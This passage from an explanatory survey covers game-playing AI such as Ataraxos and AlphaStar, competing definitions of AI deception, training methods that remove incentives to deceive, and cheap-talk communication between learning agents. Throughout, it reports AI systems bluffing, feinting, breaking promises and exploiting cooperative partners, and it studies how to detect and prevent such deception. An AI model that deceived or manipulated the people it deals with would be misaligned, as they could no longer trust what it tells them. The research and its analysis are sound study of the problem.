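where *q* is the move's estimated value on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, ρ is its probability under the random reference policy, and π is its probability under the trained policy. The weights α and β are 0.002 and 0.02. Suppose two moves start out equally likely under both policies and one has a value 0.02 higher, which is about one percentage point in the chance of winning. The update makes it about 2.5 times as likely as the other. Ataraxos then picks its move at random using the new probabilities, so its play remains hard to predict.

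The pull towards the trained policy was essential. With it, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Without it, search lowered the rating to 1733. The learned beliefs mattered less. When Sokota and colleagues replaced them with beliefs suited to an opponent who plays at random, the rating was still 2148.

The belief network predicts how a copy of Ataraxos would have placed its pieces, not how the particular opponent would, and the program does not adapt during a match. The programmers gave the networks information that is useful for concealment. For each piece, the input records which ranks that piece has threatened, fled from or declined to attack. The input also includes the probabilities that an opponent would assign to the ranks of Ataraxos's pieces if they assumed random play. The program learned how to use this information through self-play.

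### Results against the best human players

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer was paid $1,000 plus a bonus for each game he won or drew. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. Ataraxos then played 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship, winning 38 and losing 2.

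Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces and players take more risks. This version played four series of 50 games against three two-time world champions. The belief network was not ready for the first three series, so it played them without search.

| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
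| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The third result could easily be luck. But if the games were independent, a program no better than its opponents would have less than a 1.3 in 100,000 chance of an overall record this good.

Training Ataraxos, the main Stratego program, cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on the recollection of one of its developers. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

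The evidence on bluffing is thinner. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* makes all 20 games available to watch, but Sokota and colleagues don't count the bluffs or measure how well they worked. They report only what players noticed. Ataraxos's pieces were harder to identify from their movements than a human player's. It used some bluffs less often than people do, and used others that people consider far too risky. It was also more willing to accept a draw in the opening when attacking would, on average, have left it worse off. Players said it seemed unnaturally lucky, with opponents always doing what suited it. Reading opponents well might give that impression, but so might a randomised policy that leaves opponents with only bad guesses.

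### The same method in Hanabi and dou dizhu

In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards, so hiding information would be disastrous. Together they build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Sokota and colleagues used the same combination of damped self-play, belief network and search, and set records for every number of players from two to five.

| Players | Average score | Perfect games | Perfect games without search |
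|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% | 70% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% | 78% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% | 69% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% | 27% |

These scores are evidence that the copies inform each other, since a team is very unlikely to get close to 25 unless its players learn what they are holding. They do not show that the copies could play with strangers, because each team had trained together.

The Chinese card game dou dizhu calls for both skills. One player, the landlord, plays against two peasants, who win or lose together, and the side of the first player to run out of cards wins. The peasants can help each other only through the cards they play, which the landlord also sees. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.199 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.015. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially good at coordinating the peasants. But when they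 compared the program with and without search, the landlord gained about as much from it as the peasants did. They also did not measure how much the peasants' play revealed to each other or to the landlord.

Nothing in the learning rule favours hiding or revealing. The program learned to hide information that an opponent could use and to reveal information that a partner could use, which suggests that the payoffs determine which it learns. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the games differ in their rules as well as their payoffs, and Hanabi gives players a special move for passing on information. The researchers also tuned the training for each game. The weight on randomness fell to about four-fifths of its original value in Hanabi, while the weight of the penalty for Stratego moves fell to about a twenty-fifth. A stricter test would keep Stratego's board and pieces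 but reward both players for the same result.

The learning rule still matters, because it affects whether training reaches the behaviour that the payoffs reward. Stratego rewards concealment under any training schedule, but a badly chosen schedule left the program predictable. In all three games, any two players are either complete allies or complete opponents, so the results give little guidance about Diplomacy, where a player may need to inform an ally one turn and mislead the same ally the next.

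### Generals.io, with only a win to aim for

The Generals.io agent built by Straka and colleagues achieved superhuman play under hidden information with a simpler version of this approach. In Generals.io, each player expands across a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base. Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones, plus each player's total land and troops. They can feint on one side and attack on the other, or send an army around the opponent unseen. Straka and colleagues describe such deception as natural to the game, but they did not measure how often their agent used it.

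The training objective combined the reward for winning with a small bonus for randomness, which serves a similar purpose to Ataraxos's penalty. An earlier agent, zero v3, had relied on extra hand-designed rewards because self-play without them had produced an overly aggressive policy that was easy to exploit. In new tests, such rewards still sped up learning, but the lead of agents trained with them shrank from 150 Elo points after 24 hours to 90 after 48. The final agent trained for much longer without them and beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games, losing the other to a connection failure.

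The agent also learned something about where the opponent's general might be. Straka and colleagues examined the network's 56 attention heads, which determine what parts of the input it uses. They divided the map into 64 patches and found one head that tended to focus on the general before the player had seen it. After the two sides had met, this head focused on the correct patch 32 per cent of the time and within one patch of it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 and 12 per cent for random guessing. They did not establish whether the agent relies on this head to choose moves.

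## When a bluff, a lie or a broken promise counts as deception

Researchers disagree about whether a program that bluffs is deceiving anyone. Perolat and colleagues used the word "deception" only for convenience when describing DeepNash's play. But *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) includes a bluff by the poker program Pluribus in its survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive. Some definitions of deception are based only on the effects of a program's behaviour, while others also require an intention.

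### Definitions by effect and by intention

Park and colleagues say that a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. Their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it is controversial whether AI systems have them. They argue that what matters for risk is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a similar definition from research on animals, where attributing intentions is also difficult.

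The traditional definition in philosophy is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Ward, Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea to programs in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using diagrams of cause and effect called structural causal games. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate this causal definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

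1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the proposition was false.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) explain intention in a similar way in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it, because he would still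 start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues apply the full definition to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this move but not the type, and chooses whether to attack. The main chain of causes is:

signaller's type → signaller's move → target's move → signaller's payoff

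The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for making the move its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The table gives the signaller's payoffs.

| Signaller's policy | When strong | When weak | Average |
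|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat when weak, if the target were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending is better for the signaller than the honest policy of retreating when weak, but only because it prevents an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would be better, so the signaller intends to cause the target's decision not to attack. The target does not attack a weak signaller, just as it would not if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not express a belief that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so the weak signaller deceives the target.

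Yet the target is right about the odds, since nine in ten of the signallers it sees defending are strong, and leaving them alone is its best response. The causal definition treats a target that acts on the high probability that a signaller is strong as believing that it is strong. The definition also requires the signaller to cause the target's decision intentionally, but does not separately require it to cause the false belief. A signaller that exploited a mistake the target had already made might therefore count as deceiving it.

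### Why a bluff is usually not a lie

Unlike deception, lying requires a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the most widely accepted definition, in which a liar makes a statement they believe to be false, intending another person to believe it. Many philosophers also require the speaker to assert the statement, which on some accounts means guaranteeing that it is true. This requirement would exclude a deceptive joke, for example, but other philosophers reject it. A poker bet or a troop movement can deceive, but it cannot be a lie because it is not a statement.

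In liar's poker, players do make statements. If two players have three digits each, a player with no 2s who bids "four 2s" knows that the bid is false, because the opponent can have at most three. Under the traditional definition, this is a lie if the player intends the opponent to believe it. The philosopher Thomas Carson would disagree, because he thinks a statement is a lie only if the speaker guarantees its truth. He gives the example of two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does this routinely. In his view, neither is lying, because neither guarantees that what they say is true.

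A simpler definition for programs is that a statement is a lie if its content conflicts with the speaker's own information or plan. The false bid is then a lie, although the rules allow it. This definition does not settle whether the bid wrongs the opponent.

### Five cases

| Case | Park and colleagues' definition | Causal definition | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff in poker equilibrium | They say yes, but the opponent may have the right odds | Not if giving up is just as good for the bluffer | No |
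| Feint by AlphaStar | Yes | Yes, if it intends the opponent's response | No |
| Sincere promise, later dropped | Only if part of a pattern | Not when made | No |
| True statement chosen to mislead | Yes, if part of a pattern | Yes, if the listener is misled | Usually not |
| False statement from a model error | No, unless training makes such errors systematic | Usually not | No |

Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluff as deception because its large bet scared the other players into folding. But in Kuhn poker, an opponent with the queen can know exactly how often the bettor bluffs and still reasonably fold.

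Under the causal definition, an opponent who folds to a bluff has a false belief despite knowing the odds, because they act as though they had seen the king. But the bluff may still not count as deception, because the bluffer may not intend the fold. In equilibrium, checking the jack is as good as betting it, even with no guarantee of a fold, so the fold cannot be what makes betting preferable. Ward and colleagues' full definition does not count such unnecessary outcomes as intended.

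The result changes if bluffing is even slightly better than giving up. This happens when a player has the winning hand so often that the opponent should always fold. These bluffs meet all three conditions, as does the weak signaller's decision to defend. Trained programs only approximate equilibrium, so a tiny error in the betting rates could determine whether a bluff counts as deception, which makes the causal definition a poor fit for poker.

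AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players must scout to find out what their opponents are doing. Park and colleagues report that it learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction without planning to attack there. They cite a 2019 news article for this. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the program's training and matches but doesn't mention feints. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then played against many versions of itself, so it could have learned to feint at either stage.

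Assuming the report is accurate, a feint that reliably misleads opponents is deception by effect. To test whether AlphaStar intends this effect, a researcher could make the opponent's army move to the same place whether or not AlphaStar sends a distraction there. If AlphaStar then stopped sending the distraction, that would be evidence that it had intended the opponent's response. Park and colleagues report no such test.

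Ward and colleagues tried this approach on the language model GPT-4. When a user asked about chewing aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get them an ambulance. In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how, which is absurd. The added sentence presumably made the request look more dangerous, as well as establishing that the user would know how to make the explosive whatever GPT-4 did.

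Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found a similar problem in experiments on two families of language models. Some behaviour looked deceptive but did not come from the mechanism it suggested. In other experiments, the model's preference for misleading the recipient depended on what the recipient knew, which is better evidence of deception than the behaviour alone.

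Suppose a Diplomacy program promises to support an ally and plans to do so, but finds a better move before the turn ends. It breaks its promise, but the promise was not a lie, because it matched the program's plan at the time. Under the causal definition, the promise was not deceptive when the program made it either. If the program then says nothing so that the ally will leave a border undefended, its silence may be deception, because the ally still believes the support will come and the program no longer does.

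Park and colleagues also distinguish betrayal from premeditated deception, but their definition of deception could cover a series of sincere promises. A program might make every promise intending to keep it, yet break each one as soon as breaking it becomes advantageous. Its partners would regularly form false expectations, and the program would benefit. A test of whether each promise was sincere would miss this pattern, which matters more to a partner than what the program intended when it promised.

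A true statement can deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before. If her boyfriend concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, then on most accounts she has deceived him without lying, though some philosophers do call this a lie. A check that only compares a program's statements with the facts would miss this kind of deception.

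A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. Park and colleagues likewise do not count a system's accidental false outputs as deception. But they do count a language model's repetition of common misconceptions, because the model was trained to predict text rather than to be accurate. Many errors could come from such training, so it is hard to separate accidental errors from deception.

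The third condition of the causal definition requires only that the speaker not believe the false statement. A program that makes up an answer without any view on whether it is true could therefore deceive, if it also intends to influence the listener's decision. It can be hard to establish what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

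### Do poker players consent to bluffs?

Even if a bluff is deception, it may not wrong anyone. The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Misleading people wrongs them only if it violates their right not to be misled.
2. People can give up this right on a particular matter.
3. People who agree to play poker know that bets may be bluffs, and accept this.
4. A bluff about the cards therefore does not wrong the other players.

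The first two premises resemble the view of the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. He held that untruths told to someone who consents to hear them do not wrong that person and are not lies. The argument does not show that bluffs are harmless, since the losing player still loses money.

The third premise limits where the argument applies. *The Moral Poker Face* accepts bluffing in poker but argues that people in everyday situations don't share the knowledge that bluffing is part of the game. Consenting to one kind of deception also doesn't mean consenting to every kind. The people who played DeepNash on Gravon accepted that their opponent would hide its pieces, but they didn't know it was a program.

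A further objection is that a program trained only to win does not represent the players' consent. Counterfactual regret minimisation calculates what each bet would earn, and the calculation does not include what the players agreed to. This does not refute the argument from consent, which depends on the players' agreement and not on the bluffer's reasons, but it means that consent cannot explain why the program bluffs. A person may bluff at poker and still be honest when selling a car, because they recognise the difference. If the payoffs and available actions were the same in both situations, the program's training would give it no reason to behave differently.

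### Training a program to gain nothing from deception

Designers could instead change the reward the agent learns from. To prevent deception, Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed using a method developed in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The designer chooses something the agent should not use as a means to its goal, such as another player's beliefs, and calculates the agent's reward during training as if its actions had no influence on it. The agent still learns from the other effects of its actions.

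In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets the 10. The new objective calculates rewards during training as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

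The researchers then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Similarly, a program trained in this way could exploit a false belief that arose by accident, even if it didn't try to create one.

Sahbane and colleagues tested the method on deception in two small games. In the war game, they removed the influence of the signaller's move on the target's move during training. The signaller then learned to retreat when weak. Under the game's payoffs, this honest behaviour earns it an average of 2.8 per game instead of 2.9.

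In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a number to the target, which bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller normally gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The method failed here because all of the signaller's reward depended on influencing the target. The signaller learned nothing, and the target had to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. With an honest signaller, the target would have won every time. As the researchers note, the method also prevents an agent from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate with people, which would be a serious loss in Diplomacy.

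An alternative called shielding worked better. Training starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy passes a check for deception. This produced the best honest policy in both games. However, the check went through every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger games, and the target's policy stayed fixed throughout.

Path-specific objectives also require the designer to know in advance which causes affect which outcomes, which of them to protect, and how the protected part would have developed without the agent's influence. For sequential decisions, experiments alone generally cannot reveal these separate effects, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. In Diplomacy, the designer would have to estimate what an ally would have believed if the program had sent different messages or none.

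The method also assumes that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on simulated recommendation systems whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat.

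## When messages between self-interested learners carry information

A lie can mislead only a listener who pays attention to messages, and listeners have reason to do so only if messages usually carry some information. In many games the messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone. Cheap talk is useless between players with completely opposed interests, because whatever the sender gained by being believed, the receiver would lose. If their interests partly agree, messages can carry some information, and game theory gives an exact limit on how much in one simple case.

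### How much a biased sender can reveal

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. In the best-known version of the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender sees a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action *a*. Their payoffs are

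receiver: −(a − θ)², sender: −(a − θ − b)².

The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias, *b*. The sender is like a builder who knows how much work a house needs and wants the owner to pay for slightly more.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the receiver believes every report. A sender who sees 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the action they want. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, so the sender would add another 0.1, and so on. Exact reports therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

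Vague reports can. Suppose the sender says "low" if the number is below some cut *c* and "high" otherwise. The receiver's best responses are the midpoints of the two intervals, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. A sender who sees exactly *c* must find these two actions equally good, so their ideal action, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

When *b* is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.2 would like an action of 0.3. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.35, while truthfully saying "low" falls short by only 0.15. The sender would still like to exaggerate a little, but it tells the truth because the only lie available would raise the action too far.

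An equilibrium with three messages is impossible here. The same calculation shows that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 in this case. Three intervals would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *x* is zero. As the bias grows, the cut between the two remaining messages moves down, and it reaches zero when *b* is 1/4. At or above that bias, messages carry no information.

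Both players lose from this. The table gives their average losses when *b* is 0.1.

| What the receiver learns | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact number | 0 | 0.010 |

Before seeing the number, the sender would willingly promise to report it exactly, but after seeing it, they would want to exaggerate. A promise made through cheap talk is not binding, so it cannot prevent this.

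Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this interval form under much more general payoffs. They also found that, under some further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium gives both players a higher expected payoff than any other, as calculated before the sender learns anything, and that the receiver does better in it as the players' preferences become more similar.

### Messages that cost something

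A sender may be able to persuade others with an expensive message when free ones fail. Suppose a buyer would pay $300 more for a machine they believed to be sound. If claiming soundness is free, sellers of faulty machines will do it too, so the buyer learns nothing from the claim. But suppose the seller can offer a guarantee that costs $100 in expected repairs on a sound machine and $500 on a faulty one. Offering it would gain the seller of a sound machine $200 and lose the seller of a faulty one $200, so the buyer can infer from the guarantee that the machine is sound.

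The guarantee carries information because its cost differs between machines. If it cost $100 for every machine, every seller would offer it. A cost that is the same for everyone can still be informative if some senders gain more than others from being believed. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a sender who can publicly waste money can reach equilibria in the Crawford–Sobel game that talk alone cannot. Messages can also carry information if the receiver can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

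An unreliable channel can carry information that a reliable one cannot. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which the sender's carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible states. If it arrives, the receiver learns the state, but if it doesn't, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never released. With a reliable pigeon, its absence would have revealed the other state, and the players could not have communicated at all. The paper also proves that, in the version of the Crawford–Sobel game above, a small amount of noise can benefit the players at almost every level of bias.

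### Why learners get stuck in babbling

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what the sender knows and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would learn nothing by listening and the sender can't influence a receiver who isn't listening. This equilibrium exists even if the players want exactly the same thing.

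Babbling is a particular problem for programs that learn by trial and error. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, both players want the action to match it, and the sender starts by choosing between messages A and B at random. The receiver's best action is 0.5 after either message. The sender loses 0.25 whichever message it tries, so it has no reason to learn to use A for one state and B for the other, and the receiver has no reason to treat the messages differently.

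A small chance imbalance in the sender's messages can break the deadlock if the receiver tracks it closely enough. Suppose the sender sends A 51 per cent of the time in state 1 and 49 per cent of the time in state 0. A receiver that has learned these frequencies will choose 0.51 after A and 0.49 after B. In state 1, the sender now loses 0.240 with A and 0.260 with B, so it learns to send A more often there and, by the same logic, B more often in state 0. As the messages become more informative, the receiver responds to them more strongly, and the gap between the sender's two losses grows.

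Messages carry no information when the sender's bias is large. If the sender wants the action to be 0.6 higher than the state, A is the better message for it to send in both states, so it learns to always send A, and the receiver can't infer the state from the message.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analysed this process in the Crawford–Sobel game. Their sender uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state and favours the messages with the highest estimates. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and plays a best response to it. Calvano and colleagues proved that, if the sender and receiver have the same interests, learning cannot settle on babbling. With 21 possible states, any policy it settles on must deliver at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication. In 1,000 simulations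 that started from babbling, the sender and receiver always achieved between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of that gain.

None of these simulations reached 100 per cent, and neither did 1,000 others that started with a perfectly truthful sender. A learner has to experiment, so it sometimes sends the wrong message. The receiver allows for this by choosing an action slightly closer to the middle of the range. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating, and the most extreme states end up sharing a message. When experimentation declined much more slowly, the sender almost always learned to reveal the state fully.

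### Bargainers with a free channel

It has been harder to get neural networks that learn alongside each other to start communicating. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a random collection of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private values for the three items. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they did not agree within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing.

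The agents had up to two ways to communicate. One was to see each other's proposals, which bound the proposer if accepted. The other was to exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, which committed them to nothing and had no meaning unless the agents gave them one. When proposals were hidden, agents still had to accept or reject them.

In selfish pairs, each agent was trained to increase its own payoff, while in "prosocial" pairs both were trained to increase the sum of their payoffs. The table gives the total payoff, averaged over 20 training runs, as a share of the maximum possible.

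| Training objective | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Joint payoff | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The free channel didn't help the selfish agents. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other got everything, apparently at random. When they could see each other's proposals, they compromised. Sharing the same interests didn't ensure that the prosocial agents used every channel well. They did best with symbols alone, and adding visible proposals made their results worse, which Cao and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

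To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers trained a separate network to work out the agents' private values from their messages. A baseline without the messages identified an agent's value for an item 20 per cent of the time. For prosocial pairs, the network was right 81 per cent of the time for the second agent but only 26 per cent for the first, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 25 and 21 per cent.

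Training on joint payoffs also made agents easy to exploit. In another experiment, a selfish agent trained with a community of five selfish and five prosocial agents. When only the free channel was open, it got nearly everything it valued from the prosocial agents.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel's theory in support. Their conclusion is stronger than the theory, since two messages still carry information in the example above even though the sender is biased. The theory rules out perfect communication between players with different interests, but it rules out all communication only if the difference is large enough. Still, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that other researchers also saw cheap talk fail among self-interested agents, in longer games where each agent is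 tempted to act at the group's expense.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested how conflict between a sender and a receiver affects communication. Each had a target on a circle, and the angle between the targets ranged from 0°, where both wanted the same point, to 180°, where they wanted opposite points. Neural networks trained with standard methods learned to communicate under partial conflict, but they communicated less as the angle grew, and communication was negligible from 120° onwards.

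When the same researchers repeated the bargaining experiment, one agent came to dominate and learned to hide its proposals, since it had nothing to gain from revealing them. After they changed the rule for ending the game, self-interested agents did communicate. Both the rules and self-interest therefore contributed to the failure to communicate in the original experiment.

### Two learners in the Crawford–Sobel game

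Neither the circle game nor the bargaining game has a known set of equilibria to compare the learners with. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) avoids this problem by using a simplified version of the Crawford–Sobel game. The state was one of six numbers (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1), the sender had six messages, and the receiver had eleven actions. Both players learned by trial and error from their own payoffs, experimenting less over time. Neither remembered earlier rounds, so the receiver could not punish a lie. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

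The gaps between the states make honesty slightly easier than in the continuous game. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because a sender who exaggerates has to overstate the number by at least 0.2. Some communication is possible up to a bias of 0.3, where a sender who sees 0 is indifferent between the action 0 and the action 0.6, the receiver's best response to a message that means "anything but 0".

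All the simulations settled down, nearly always at or very close to a Nash equilibrium. Even at the worst levels of bias, a player could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best response, compared with a loss of about 0.117 for a receiver who learns nothing. The learners' behaviour depended on the bias:

| Bias | What theory allows | What the learners did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Full truthfulness, among many other equilibria | Full truthfulness only near zero, then less and less information |
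| 0.1 to 0.3 | Partial information | The most informative equilibrium or the second most informative |
| Above 0.3 | Babbling only | Babbling |

The learners tended to drop to the second most informative equilibrium when the sender was almost indifferent between it and the most informative one. More experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium. These results also held with three or nine states and with different payoff formulas.

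In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the sender did better than under babbling, but the receiver did worse and would have been better off ignoring the messages and always taking the same action. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions. *Emergent Communication under Competition* calls this kind of influence manipulation and distinguishes it from communication that benefits both players. Measuring how much information the messages carry would not distinguish the two.

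### Messages whose meaning keeps changing

Calvano and colleagues also studied biased senders, and their results suggest that learners can communicate more than an equilibrium allows. They proved that when the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, their learning sender never settles on any equilibrium of the game. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the meanings of the messages kept changing indefinitely, but both players still did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

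The highest states all shared one or more fixed messages. In each lower state, the sender learned to use the message for a slightly higher state, as expected of a biased sender. This left the lowest message unused, except in occasional experiments. The receiver therefore took it to mean that the state could be anything and responded with an action near the middle of the range. The sender then began using the message in middling states, where that response was attractive, and the cycle continued. At any moment, most of the messages used below the highest states identified the state almost exactly.

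The receiver benefits only by keeping up with these changes. In the model, the receiver knows the sender's current policy at every step, but few people who take advice from an algorithm know its current policy. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender, but they have not tested this. They also tried versions in which some receivers took messages at face value. In these versions, the sender showed the same patterns of learning and tended to use messages in their natural sense.

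Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled down in a very similar game. Two possible reasons for the difference are that their receiver learned by trial and error instead of responding perfectly, and that both of their players eventually stopped experimenting, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sender never stopped completely. Reducing experimentation more slowly helped Condorelli and Furlan's learners communicate, but it left Calvano and colleagues' biased sender worse off.

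### Telling information from decoration

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent's messages can match its actions even when the agents are not communicating. The paper separates two conditions, both of which are required for communication. "Positive signalling" means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or what it does. "Positive listening" means that a message changes what the other agent does.

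A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = sum over a and m of p(a, m) × log[p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

It is zero if the message carries no information about the action. If there are two equally likely actions and the message always reveals which is coming, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with payoff tables like that of the prisoner's dilemma, but with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Speaker consistency was clearly above zero, and one agent seemed to be announcing its next move. They then trained new agents in the same way, but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency hardly changed, even though no information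 could get through.

| Training set-up | Speaker consistency, two actions each | Speaker consistency, eight actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced at random | 0.198 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show that the messages resembled announcements only because each agent normally used one network for both its messages and its actions. To choose an action, the network had to sort situations by the action they called for, and the part that produced messages picked up this sorting even without training. With separate networks, the effect almost disappeared.

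Detecting whether an agent listens to messages requires an intervention, so Lowe and colleagues changed the message an agent received while keeping everything else the same. They then measured how much the probabilities of its actions changed, which they call the causal influence of communication. This measure was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89.3 per cent of games when each agent had two actions, and in 99.9 per cent when each had eight. The listeners had little reason to use the messages, since they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

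Cutting off the channel after training is a less reliable test, because a neural network may perform badly without its usual input even if that input was meaningless. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second pair without a channel and comparing the payoffs. Their prosocial agents earned more with the channel, which is evidence of listening, and the network that recovered the speaker's private values from the messages provides evidence of signalling. The network's accuracy is only informative when compared with a baseline. It predicted the selfish agents' final proposals with 94 per cent accuracy, but it did just as well without the messages, because those agents nearly always asked for everything.

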